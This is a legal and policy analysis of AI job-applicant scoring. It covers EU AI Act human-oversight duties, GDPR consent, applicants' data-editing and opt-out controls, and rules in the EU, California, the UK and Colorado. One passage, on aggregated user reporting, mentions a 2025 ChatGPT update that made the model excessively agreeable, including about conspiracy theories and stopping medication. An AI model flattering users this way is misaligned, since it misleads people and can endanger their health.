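Suppose an employer automatically rejects every applicant with a score below 50. If the applicants explicitly and freely consented, the GDPR could permit this without a recruiter being involved in the decision. But under Article 22(3) the employer must still let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. That intervention has to come from the employer's side, as the data controller, so telling applicants to review their own profiles would not satisfy the rule.

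This safeguard differs from oversight under Article 14 because it helps one person, on request, after a decision, whereas an overseer has to watch the system while it is running. Article 22 also applies only to solely automated decisions, although the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a score can count as one if the recipient draws strongly on it. Even so, EU data protection law requires a human to be available even when a person has consented to a decision made without one.

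Permission under Article 22 of the GDPR would not settle the AI Act question, because both laws apply to the service. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, contrasts the GDPR's roots in fundamental rights with the AI Act's roots in product safety. Product safety rules seldom let users waive requirements. For example, a buyer cannot agree to a new car without brakes, partly because brakes also protect other people on the road.

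### A ban that consent lifts

One recent addition to the AI Act makes a practice's legality depend on consent. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(ba) has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person, unless that person has consented. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The first four are the GDPR's conditions for consent, and "explicit" is the stricter standard from its Article 22.

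Such a realistic image of someone is wrong largely because they haven't agreed to it, so their consent removes the main reason for the ban. But the main risks of a hiring score are that it is inaccurate or discriminatory, and it can be both even if every applicant has agreed to it.

Even here, providers have to do more than ask users to promise that the people depicted have consented. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards when such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. The recitals mention measures such as filtering outputs and detecting abuse. William Fry concludes that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would find it hard to show that its safeguards are adequate. A provider of a general image tool therefore needs technical safeguards, even though the people depicted could consent.

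By contrast, the ban on emotion recognition at work has exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for consent, so an employee's willing agreement does not make it legal for software to read their mood.

### How much the silence proves

Articles 60 and 5(1)(ba) mention consent, but Article 14 doesn't. The obvious inference is that the lawmakers name consent when they want it to have a legal effect, so it has none under Article 14. Lawyers sometimes call this reasoning *expressio unius*.

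The inference has some support. The lawmakers knew how to write a consent rule, since the 2024 Act defines informed consent for testing and devotes a separate article to it. In July 2026 they added the consent exception on intimate imagery in the same regulation that postponed the human oversight rules, but they did not change the wording of Article 14.

But it is easy to read too much into this silence. Lawmakers may never have considered whether an applicant's consent could count as an oversight measure. The exception on intimate imagery came two years after Article 14, in response to a different problem, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers meant in 2024. Article 5 also determines which practices are illegal, while Article 14 sets out how providers must design the systems that are allowed. And Article 14(3) leaves the choice of measures fairly open. For example, providers can use forced-error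 tests even though it does not mention them. The EU's courts interpret legislation by its wording, context and purpose, so they would be unlikely to decide the matter on silence alone.

The silence is best treated as supporting evidence against the claim that consent exempts a system from oversight, because such a large exemption would probably be written down. It doesn't show that consent is useless as one measure among others. A provider could reasonably let people refuse an assessment to reduce risk, and describe this in its risk management file.

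The argument that consent cannot replace oversight is stronger when it relies on the Act's provisions rather than its omissions. Consenting does not give applicants the abilities listed in Article 14(4). Article 60(4) lists consent and qualified oversight as separate conditions for the same test. A court could reach the same conclusion from those two provisions even without Article 5(1)(ba).

### The pending reform of the GDPR

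The GDPR rules described above are current law, but the EU is considering changes to them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to amend the GDPR and several other laws. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was part of the same package and is already in force. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day White reported, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own and that negotiations on a final text could not start until it did.

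The Commission wanted Article 22 to say that controllers may make solely automated decisions if one of the three exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The exceptions would have stayed much the same, but AK Europa objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban and making automated decisions easier. Member states also had doubts. A Council draft appeared to have dropped the restructuring by March 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

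A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, brings back the right not to be subject to such decisions. It keeps the exception for explicit consent and the right to human intervention by the controller where a decision is based on consent or a contract. Consent would therefore have the same limited effect under this draft as it has now.

The contract exception, however, would become easier to use. According to a recital in the May draft, a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. An employer with thousands of applications might then argue that automatic filtering is necessary for entering into employment contracts, and would not need the applicants' consent, though applicants could still ask for a human to intervene.

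The May draft is not the Council's final position. White and the technology law society SCL (2026) summarise the main GDPR changes in the October position without mentioning Article 22. The omission may mean that the Council wants only minor changes to that article, but it is weak evidence about the exact wording.

A second proposal, the Commission's draft Article 88c, would confirm that companies may rely on "legitimate interest" to process personal data in AI systems, a legal ground that does not require consent. Controllers that use this ground must currently identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's rights do not override it. In May the Council reduced the provision to a recital. In September it returned as an article, now called Article 88 bis, and it remained in the 2 October text that the Council presidency put forward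 as its negotiating mandate.

Commentators disagree about how much this would change. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the privacy group noyb reads the approved text as a presumption that companies have an overriding interest, so they would not need users' consent. European Law Blog is more cautious. It notes that the three-part test formally stays in place and that the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest for AI in suitable cases. But it warns that lawmakers would answer the first part of the test in advance for a whole technology, which could influence how controllers and authorities approach the other two parts.

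The cautious reading fits the wording better. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes the September draft, which allows processing for a legitimate interest "in accordance with Article 6(1)(f)", the provision that contains the test. But the draft covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development. European Law Blog points out that this includes data about users and about other people whose details they enter.

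Article 88 bis would give the job-matching service more reason to drop the consent box and rely on legitimate interest. Applicants would then have a right to object to the processing, which is weaker than choosing beforehand because the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The maker would also lose the consent it now presents as a form of oversight.

The May draft would also give people's control over their data a direct legal effect. It would allow biometric data, such as a fingerprint or face scan, to be used to confirm someone's identity if the data or the means of verification are under that person's "sole control". A recital defines this to mean that the person must be able to decide when and how the data is used, and the controller must not be technically able to read it in decrypted form. An applicant whose profile is stored on the service's servers has far less control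 than this.

None of these proposals would relax the duty to provide human oversight. The May draft lists the laws it would amend, and the AI Act is not among them. A service that no longer needed consent to process profiles would still have to meet Article 14.

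## What data-sharing, editing and opt-out controls can correct

Applicants consent to the job-matching service once, but its settings page lets them choose which data to share, edit their profile, or leave the automated assessment at any time. These controls can prevent some mistakes, but how many depends on where the mistakes come from.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. The software first parses the CV and the job description, extracting facts such as job titles and dates from free text. It turns these facts into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a computer can compare. It then scores each applicant, based on either how closely their vector matches the job's or a language model's recommendation. It ranks the applicants into a shortlist, and HR staff make the decision.

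A settings page lets applicants correct only the information that goes into the system. Software can misread CVs because people lay them out in so many ways, and an applicant who can see the parsed profile may notice that it has merged two jobs or missed a diploma. But nobody can tell by looking at a vector that it undervalues foreign degrees. Even the system's provider may not know this. Punzi and colleagues point out that a provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may struggle to get technical information about it.

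### Choosing what to share

A data-sharing control shows applicants which kinds of data the service requests and lets them withhold some before it calculates a score. This is useful for data that is irrelevant to the job or could unfairly count against them, such as a photograph or date of birth.

Withholding an item does not always keep the information out of the score, because other data can reveal it, as a graduation year indicates someone's approximate age. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, a hiring software company, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The games did not overtly contain demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, but the study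 still found racial disparities in the recommendations for many positions.

Leaving a field blank can also reveal information about an applicant. Suppose one applicant in five has a long gap in employment, and half of these applicants leave their employment dates blank, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 with a gap and 40 without one leave the dates blank, so about 71% of the blanks come from people with a gap. A model trained on such data can mark down everyone who leaves the dates blank, including the 40 who have no gap.

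*I Prefer not to Say* (2022), a paper on optional personal data, proposes that a model may not use the fact that someone has withheld an optional item. The prediction for that person must match that of a model that uses only the basic data everyone provides. The paper also requires the model to be as accurate as possible within this limit, so that people who do share the item still benefit from sharing it.

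A provider could build the job-matching service this way, but an applicant cannot tell from the settings page whether it has. Even under this rule, an applicant who leaves out a certificate to protect their privacy loses any points the certificate would have added to their score.

An applicant's choice of assessment method can also reveal something about them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on a large hiring experiment, in which applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer. Applicants benefit from having the choice if employers ignore it. But if employers treat it as a sign of ability, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even when applicants know that employers are watching their choice. This result has not been observed in real employers' behavior,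 and it concerns interviewers rather than data fields, but the same reasoning applies to any setting that an employer can see.

### Editing the profile

Editing is the most direct way to correct wrong input data. If the service shows applicants the parsed version of their CV, and not just the file they uploaded, they can see what it has recorded about them. They can correct mistakes before scoring, or afterwards if the service recalculates the score.

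Editing does not help when a system draws the wrong conclusion from accurate data. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), an interview study, one jobseeker worried about software that screens out everyone who says they don't drive. A blind applicant who truthfully gives that answer may still be able to do the job, but could pass the filter only by changing the answer to a false one.

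Applicants also can't edit the examples from which a system learned. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. If those employees were unrepresentative, the model could penalise good applicants who were unlike them, even if the applicants' own records contained no errors. Pymetrics also kept the results of the games and reused them for other applications within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect someone's applications to other employers.

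Some edits that users make to their data don't correct errors. TechRadar's *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* reports a survey of 6,877 adults by the company JobAssist, in which 46% said they had received a rejection within ten minutes of applying for a job. JobAssist warned that applicants who get no explanation may rewrite their CVs to fit rules they presume the software uses. Such edits may raise a score without making it more accurate, so a service has a reason to check changes before accepting them.

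Credit reporting in the United States shows what can happen when a company has to approve corrections. Credit bureaus compile records of people's debts and payments, and consumers can dispute mistakes. A 2012 study by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, had fairly encouraging results. Of 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) identified a possible error that might affect their credit standing. After disputes, 20% of all participants had a change made to at least one report, roughly three-quarters as many people as had found a possible error. The FTC notes that in many cases the change did not affect the credit score. The researchers encouraged participants to check their reports and dispute errors, so these figures probably overstate what consumers achieve without such help.

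More recent data is worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, forwarded more than 4.6 million complaints to the three national credit bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025, according to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). About 52% were about incorrect information or a poor investigation and came from people who said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. In the latest months covered, each bureau took more than 50 days on average to reply.

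ProPublica found that one of the bureaus, Experian, resolved nearly 20% of such complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. Experian says many complaints are illegitimate, and the CFPB also reports that credit repair firms increasingly use its complaint system. That may explain the low rates, but it is a weak explanation for such a sudden fall. Equifax, which had just accepted a binding order to improve how it handles disputes, had no similar decline. ProPublica links the falls at Experian and a third bureau, TransUnion, to the weakening of the CFPB under the Trump administration.

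One consumer ProPublica interviewed, an accountant in Colorado, had a $240,000 student loan on her credit record that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. She sent the bureaus documents, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible for the debt, but the error was still there nearly a year later. She could see the error and prove it but had no power to correct it.

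Applicants on the job-matching service are better off if they can change their profile without anyone's approval. The comparison with credit reports is closer for data that comes from someone else, such as a former employer's reference or a test result. Timing is also a bigger problem in hiring, because even a reply within a day is too late if the employer has already hired someone else.

### Opting out

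Applicants can opt out without knowing what is wrong with the system, so an opt-out is the only one of the three controls that can protect them from a fault inside the model. They can usually opt out before the system scores them, and perhaps later if the service lets them withdraw. Whether opting out helps them depends on whether the employer then assesses the application by hand or drops it.

The "opt-in/out" check that Buscemi and colleagues list under user autonomy does not distinguish between these outcomes. A service could pass it while discarding the applications of people who refuse scoring. *Opting out of AI Screening of Job Applications Comes with Risks* (2024), an article from the New York accountants' association NYSSCPA, had already warned that jobseekers who opt out have no guarantee that a person will read their application.

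In data from one vendor, very few people used a formal opt-out. Workable (2026), a recruiting software company, offered candidates the chance to speak to a human instead of its AI agent. Only 222 did so, or 0.1% of those who engaged with the agent. A Workable executive cautioned against concluding that candidates prefer machines, since the usual alternative had been a form, a wait and often no reply. The offer also went only to the more than 350,000 candidates the agent had chosen to contact after evaluating 1.2 million applications. Those with most to gain from a human assessment were probably among the other 850,000 or so.

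In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They assigned some applicants to a human interviewer, some to an AI voice agent, and let others choose. Of those with a choice, 78% took the AI, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to do so. Human recruiters assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. About 9.7% of applicants assigned to the AI received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human, so choosing a human would not necessarily have improved an applicant's chances. But the AI asked the questions and did not score the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about opting out of AI scoring.

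Surveys suggest that many more people leave quietly. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) reports that 38% of 2,950 active jobseekers had abandoned a hiring process because it included an AI interview. Greenhouse sells hiring software, and its question covers every job the respondents had ever applied for, so the figure is not comparable with Workable's 0.1%. People can't opt out of an assessment they don't know about, and in the same survey 70% said that nobody had clearly told them in advance that AI would evaluate them.

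Some people stay away when employers disclose that they use AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews, interprets a pattern of dropouts as a sign of how hard people were looking for a job, not of their ability alone, so those who leave are not necessarily the weakest candidates.

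The value of an opt-out also depends on whether people can afford to use it. In a survey of 6,731 jobseekers by the company Use.AI, reported in TechRadar's *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, 29% of employed respondents had withdrawn from a hiring process over an AI interview, compared with 14% of those without work. If this pattern holds generally, an opt-out that ends the application gives the least protection to the people who most need a job.

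Jobseekers value having an opt-out. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US jobseekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed at random in features such as who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could ask for a human evaluation from the start. Offering this option made people about 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system, while cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made them about 28 points more likely to do so.

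The value people placed on the opt-out varied by less than 3 points between the lowest and highest error rates. If they valued it only as a way to avoid errors, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that this is consistent with people valuing such features partly for their own sake, perhaps because they signal respect, though the experiment could not show why. They also cite work from 2018 in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much. So a control's popularity is poor evidence that it corrects anything.

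### The controls and the five abilities

The table compares the controls with the five abilities Article 14(4) requires overseers to have. It assumes the controls work as described and the service recalculates the score after an edit. The two kinds of opt-out have separate rows because their effects are so different.

| Control | (a) Understand and monitor the system | (b) Stay aware of automation bias | (c) Interpret the output | (d) Disregard or override the output | (e) Intervene or stop |
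|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data to share | No, shows only the inputs | No | No | No | Partly, keeps an item out of one's own assessment |
| Editing the profile | Partly, can reveal errors in one's own data | No | No | No, but may produce a new score | Partly, changes one's own assessment |
| Opt-out with a human assessment | No | No | No | Partly, the employer decides one case without a score | Own assessment only |
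| Opt-out that ends the application | No | No | No | No, the employer makes no hiring decision on the merits | Own assessment only |

None of the controls helps with automation bias, because that risk lies with the recruiter, who never uses them. A service could fill some gaps in the interpretation column by showing applicants their score with an explanation, but that would be an additional feature, and the recruiter would need the explanation too.

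All the partial entries concern the applicant's own case, and combining the three controls does not change this.

### An illustration with 10,000 applicants

An invented example shows how much depends on the source of the errors. Suppose 10,000 people apply through the service and 4,000 are suitable. Wrong input data pushes 120 of the suitable applicants below the cut-off, and errors in the model push down another 400. The service therefore rejects 520 of the 4,000 suitable applicants, or 13%.

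If all of the 120 noticed the errors in their data and corrected them in time, the controls would prevent 120 of the 520 wrongful rejections, or about 23%. Editing could not prevent more, because the other 400 have nothing in their profiles to correct. If half of the 120 corrected their data, the controls would prevent 60 wrongful rejections, or about 12%. If only one in five did, they would prevent 24, or less than 5%.

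Suppose another 200 suitable applicants opt out of scoring, while the original 4,000 make their corrections as before, leaving 460 wrongful rejections. If opting out ends the application, the employer loses all 200, for a total of 660 suitable people lost. Without any controls, the service would have scored these 200 too. At the same 13% error rate, it would have wrongly rejected 26 of them and 520 of the original applicants, for a total of 546. In this case the settings page as a whole does more harm than good, even though the editing function works.

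If a person assesses the 200 instead and wrongly rejects one in ten, the employer loses 20 of them, and the total is 480. That is better than 546, but most of the improvement comes from the corrections, and the opt-out prevents only six wrongful rejections compared with scoring all 200 at the original error rate. If the human assessor wrongly rejected 15%, the 200 would have done better to stay in the automated system.

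The example leaves out unsuitable applicants, some of whom might get through by editing their profiles dishonestly. It also assumes that opting out doesn't delay an application or cause it to be reviewed last. The ratio of 120 to 400 is arbitrary, and a service with a bad parser and a good model would benefit more from editing. A maker relying on these controls would need to measure the ratio for its own system.

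### Why one applicant cannot see a pattern

The 520 wrongful rejections could also be spread unevenly across groups. Suppose that 3,000 of the original 4,000 suitable applicants belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority, and that the service wrongly rejects 300 of those in the majority (10%) and 220 of those in the minority (22%). A suitable applicant in the minority is more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected as one in the majority.

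A rejected applicant from either group sees only their own rejection. To discover the difference, someone must know the results of many people in both groups and be able to tell which of them were suitable. A standard statistical test requires about 72 suitable applicants in each group to distinguish the difference between rates of 10% and 22% from chance. Most applicants in the pymetrics data applied for only one position that the company screened, so they could learn little from their own results.

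Even an organisation with all the data can miss a pattern if it looks at the wrong totals. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants. As a rule of thumb, US employment authorities treat a ratio below 0.8 between a group's selection rate and the highest group's rate as a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Here the ratio was 0.9. Earlier pymetrics research, which also used pooled data, had found no cause for concern.

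Bommasani and colleagues then applied the test to each position separately, as US guidelines do, and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with such an impact. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains that the average would hide the difference if a tool often recommended Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

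Data-sharing controls can make such patterns harder to find. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could bar pymetrics from collecting it. If many applicants withhold their ethnicity to protect themselves, an overseer has less data for checking whether the system treats their group fairly. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping ethnicity data separate from scoring data and telling applicants so.

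### What applicants know that overseers don't

The maker of the service can fairly reply to these criticisms that an overseer at the employer can compare thousands of scores but knows very little about any one applicant. If the parsed profile has a two-year gap, the applicant knows at once whether they were out of work or the software dropped a job, but the recruiter can't tell. Likewise, the accountant knew that the debt on her record was her ex-husband's, which the credit bureaus had failed to find out.

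Applicants' knowledge of their own history is still needed even with human checks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that in experiments with hiring pipelines, instructions to the model and human checkpoints both reduced unsupported content in CVs, but neither removed every subtle error. An applicant might well spot a qualification they never had or a job description that exaggerates what they did, though not everyone has an incentive to report a flattering mistake.

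A correction function could therefore be one of the built-in measures under Article 14(3)(a), since it helps the overseer by providing facts they lack. This claim is more modest than saying that the applicant is the overseer, and it fits the text much better.

The function's design determines how useful it is. Applicants should see the data the system uses and have time to correct it before the employer acts on the score. The service should then recalculate the score and tell the recruiter that it has changed. If the service also passes on the corrections in a form the overseer can analyse, one applicant's edit can help others. Suppose most of the 60 people in the example who corrected their data had used the same CV template. An overseer who noticed this could have the parser fixed and every affected CV processed again. The 60 who never checked their profiles might then benefit too, which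 would raise the number of wrongful rejections prevented from 60 to 120.

Reports from applicants could even help uncover faults in the model. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that people who interact with an AI system report problems to an organisation that pools the reports and acts on the patterns it finds. They argue that such reports can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. They give the example of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it excessively agreeable, even about conspiracy theories and stopping medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand, and withdrew the update after about a week of online complaints. That fault was easy to notice and joke about, but Dai and colleagues warn that many serious faults affect only a small group and would never attract such attention.

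*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how pooled reports can reveal a difference between groups. Its method flags a group when the group's share of reports exceeds its share of the population by more than a chosen factor, correcting for the number of groups and for repeated testing as reports arrive. In past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, following COVID-19 vaccination, the method identified men aged 18 to 29 as a group at higher risk after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the factor chosen.

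In the hiring example, the minority makes up 25% of suitable applicants but 42% of those wrongly rejected. If all wrongly rejected applicants were equally likely to report, and nobody else did, the minority's share of reports would be about 1.7 times its share of suitable applicants. Even if members of the minority were up to 25% more likely than average to report a wrongful rejection, that ratio would still imply that their risk of being wrongly rejected was at least 1.35 times the average.

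Rejected applicants seldom know whether the rejection was wrong. Someone with myocarditis has symptoms and a diagnosis, but a suitable applicant with a low score may get only a standard email. Many suitable applicants would report nothing, and some unsuitable ones would report a mistake that never happened. An employer could get better evidence by having recruiters reassess a random sample of rejected applications, whether or not the applicants complained.

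Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The maker of the job-matching service would have to build one, and someone with authority over the scoring would have to read the reports and act on them.

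## Rights to opt out, get an explanation or have a human review

The maker of the job-matching service can choose whether to collect reports from rejected applicants, but some laws give applicants rights that an employer must respect. Depending on the law, applicants can refuse an automated decision, demand an explanation or have a person review their case. The maker could argue that the service has human oversight because any applicant can request a human review. EU law provides such rights in addition to oversight of the system, while some laws elsewhere come closer to accepting them as a substitute for it.

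### Notice, explanation and complaint under the AI Act

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The duty extends to advisory scores, because a score assists in making a decision. According to the recitals, the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. An applicant who knows about the score in advance can check their profile, but Article 26(11) sets no deadline for the notice.

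The right to an explanation arises only after a decision. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk on a European Commission website, the deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn, for example, that the employer read only applications that the system scored above 70.

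Article 86 does not oblige the employer to reconsider, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. That is less of a concern for advisory scores, because the GDPR's rule is limited to solely automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions by a recruiter who relied on a score.

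Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, if they have grounds to think someone has broken it. A trade union or a rival company could complain as well as an applicant. A complaint can concern the whole system, and the authority can order the provider to fix the system or take it off the market. But the authority only has to take complaints into account, so the applicant has no guarantee of a new decision.

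None of these provisions is a substitute for Article 14. The Act lists human oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems, and puts the rights to complain and to get an explanation in a later chapter, under the heading "Remedies". An employer could fully answer every request for an explanation while using a system that nobody can stop.

The duty to give notice starts in December 2027, with the other deployer duties. Article 86 is outside that part of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk start on the same date, so an applicant could hardly rely on Article 86 before then.

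### Two separate duties in the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive separates oversight of a system from review of one person's case more clearly than the AI Act does. It covers digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign deliveries to couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). The directive applies only to platforms that organise paid work as an essential part of what they do, so it probably does not cover the job-matching service, which only introduces applicants to employers.

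Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee the effects of decisions that automated systems take or support, and to evaluate those effects at least every two years with workers' representatives taking part. The people in charge must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent this from happening again, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

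Article 11 gives individual workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary training and authority. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker has not asked for them. Workers can then request a review and must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

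Suppose a platform's software rates a courier as unreliable because its map has the wrong location for a restaurant. Under Article 10(5), only a human may decide to suspend the courier's account. If that decision is wrong, the courier can have it corrected under Article 11. Other couriers who collect from the same restaurant may have lost work without noticing, and the overseers under Article 10 are responsible for finding them. If the platform finds an infringement in one worker's case, it must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future.

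Recital 39 of the directive states that platform workers often cannot refuse or withdraw consent without harming their contractual relationship, so platforms should not process their personal data on the basis of consent. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding by themselves, and no article in the chapter on algorithmic management repeats this rule. However, Article 7 bans certain practices, such as processing data on a worker's emotional state, with no exception for workers who consent. The ban applies from the start of recruitment.

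### When a human appeal replaces an opt-out in California

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology implement the state's consumer privacy law and apply from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The final definition excludes decisions with "human involvement", according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

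*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three parts of that test. A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who understands the fit score, reads the application and then decides would pass. Inviting the 20 highest-scoring applicants without opening any other applications would probably fail, even though the employer can ignore the scores.

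If the recruiter passes the test, the regulations on this technology do not apply, and applicants get neither an opt-out nor an appeal under them. California therefore lets real human involvement replace individual rights. It does not allow the reverse, which the maker argues for, because an applicant's use of a settings page does not count as human involvement.

A business that uses such technology for a significant decision must normally let people opt out and provide an alternative process for those who opt out. It can offer a human appeal instead. According to the National Law Review, the appeal must go to a qualified human reviewer who can reverse the decision. The business chooses which to offer, so an applicant may be unable to avoid the automated decision and can only appeal after it has gone against them.

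Zweifel-Keegan reports a further exception for hiring. A business needs to offer neither option if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform the job, and if the technology works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer needs evidence from many applicants to show that the technology meets this standard, so California is replacing an individual right with a condition on the system as a whole. These rules don't apply to many small employers, because the privacy law covers only businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, or those that handle or sell personal data on a large scale.

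### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rule on automated decisions in Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

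Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in taking it. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider how far profiling produced the decision, which could count against a service whose score is a profile of the applicant. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations specifying which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a technology body for London's local authorities, advises that human review must be timely, competent and meaningful rather than token.

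The rule for the intelligence services, in the same section, helps to show what "meaningful" adds. It treats a decision as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The maker's "advisory" label would help considerably under that test, since a recruiter who is free to ignore the score has that opportunity. Employers face the stricter "meaningful" test, under which an opportunity that nobody uses is unlikely to be enough.

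The other rule applies to the police, who may withhold the usual individual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. They must do this without being asked, because suspects cannot challenge a decision they don't know about.

For most other decisions, the UK now lets an organisation make the decision without a human and involve one on request. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data, for which explicit consent is one possible basis. The right to human intervention therefore replaces human involvement in the original decision. But the organisation must provide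 the intervention, as under the GDPR, and nothing in the section treats an applicant's control over their own data as human involvement.

### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was due to start on 30 June 2026, but the state replaced it with a narrower one, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's law department adopted the detailed rules on 19 November, and the duties start on 1 January 2027.

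Nobody will be able to enforce these rights straight away. The AI company xAI sued over the original law, and a federal court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the new one until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, and might not make it at all. The order also protects companies from enforcement over violations during the waiting period, according to Luitel's *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules* (2026), so an employer that does nothing in January may never be penalized.

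The replacement law keeps individual rights but drops duties concerning the system. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what was removed: the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the deployer's risk management programme, the annual impact assessment, and the duty to report problems to the attorney general within 90 days. Developers still have to document their systems' limits and explain how to monitor them, but the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions no duty on deployers to supervise a system as a whole.

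Applicants keep several rights. The employer must tell them beforehand that it uses the technology. If the employer rejects them, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. They can then ask to see and correct their personal data, and can request "meaningful human review".

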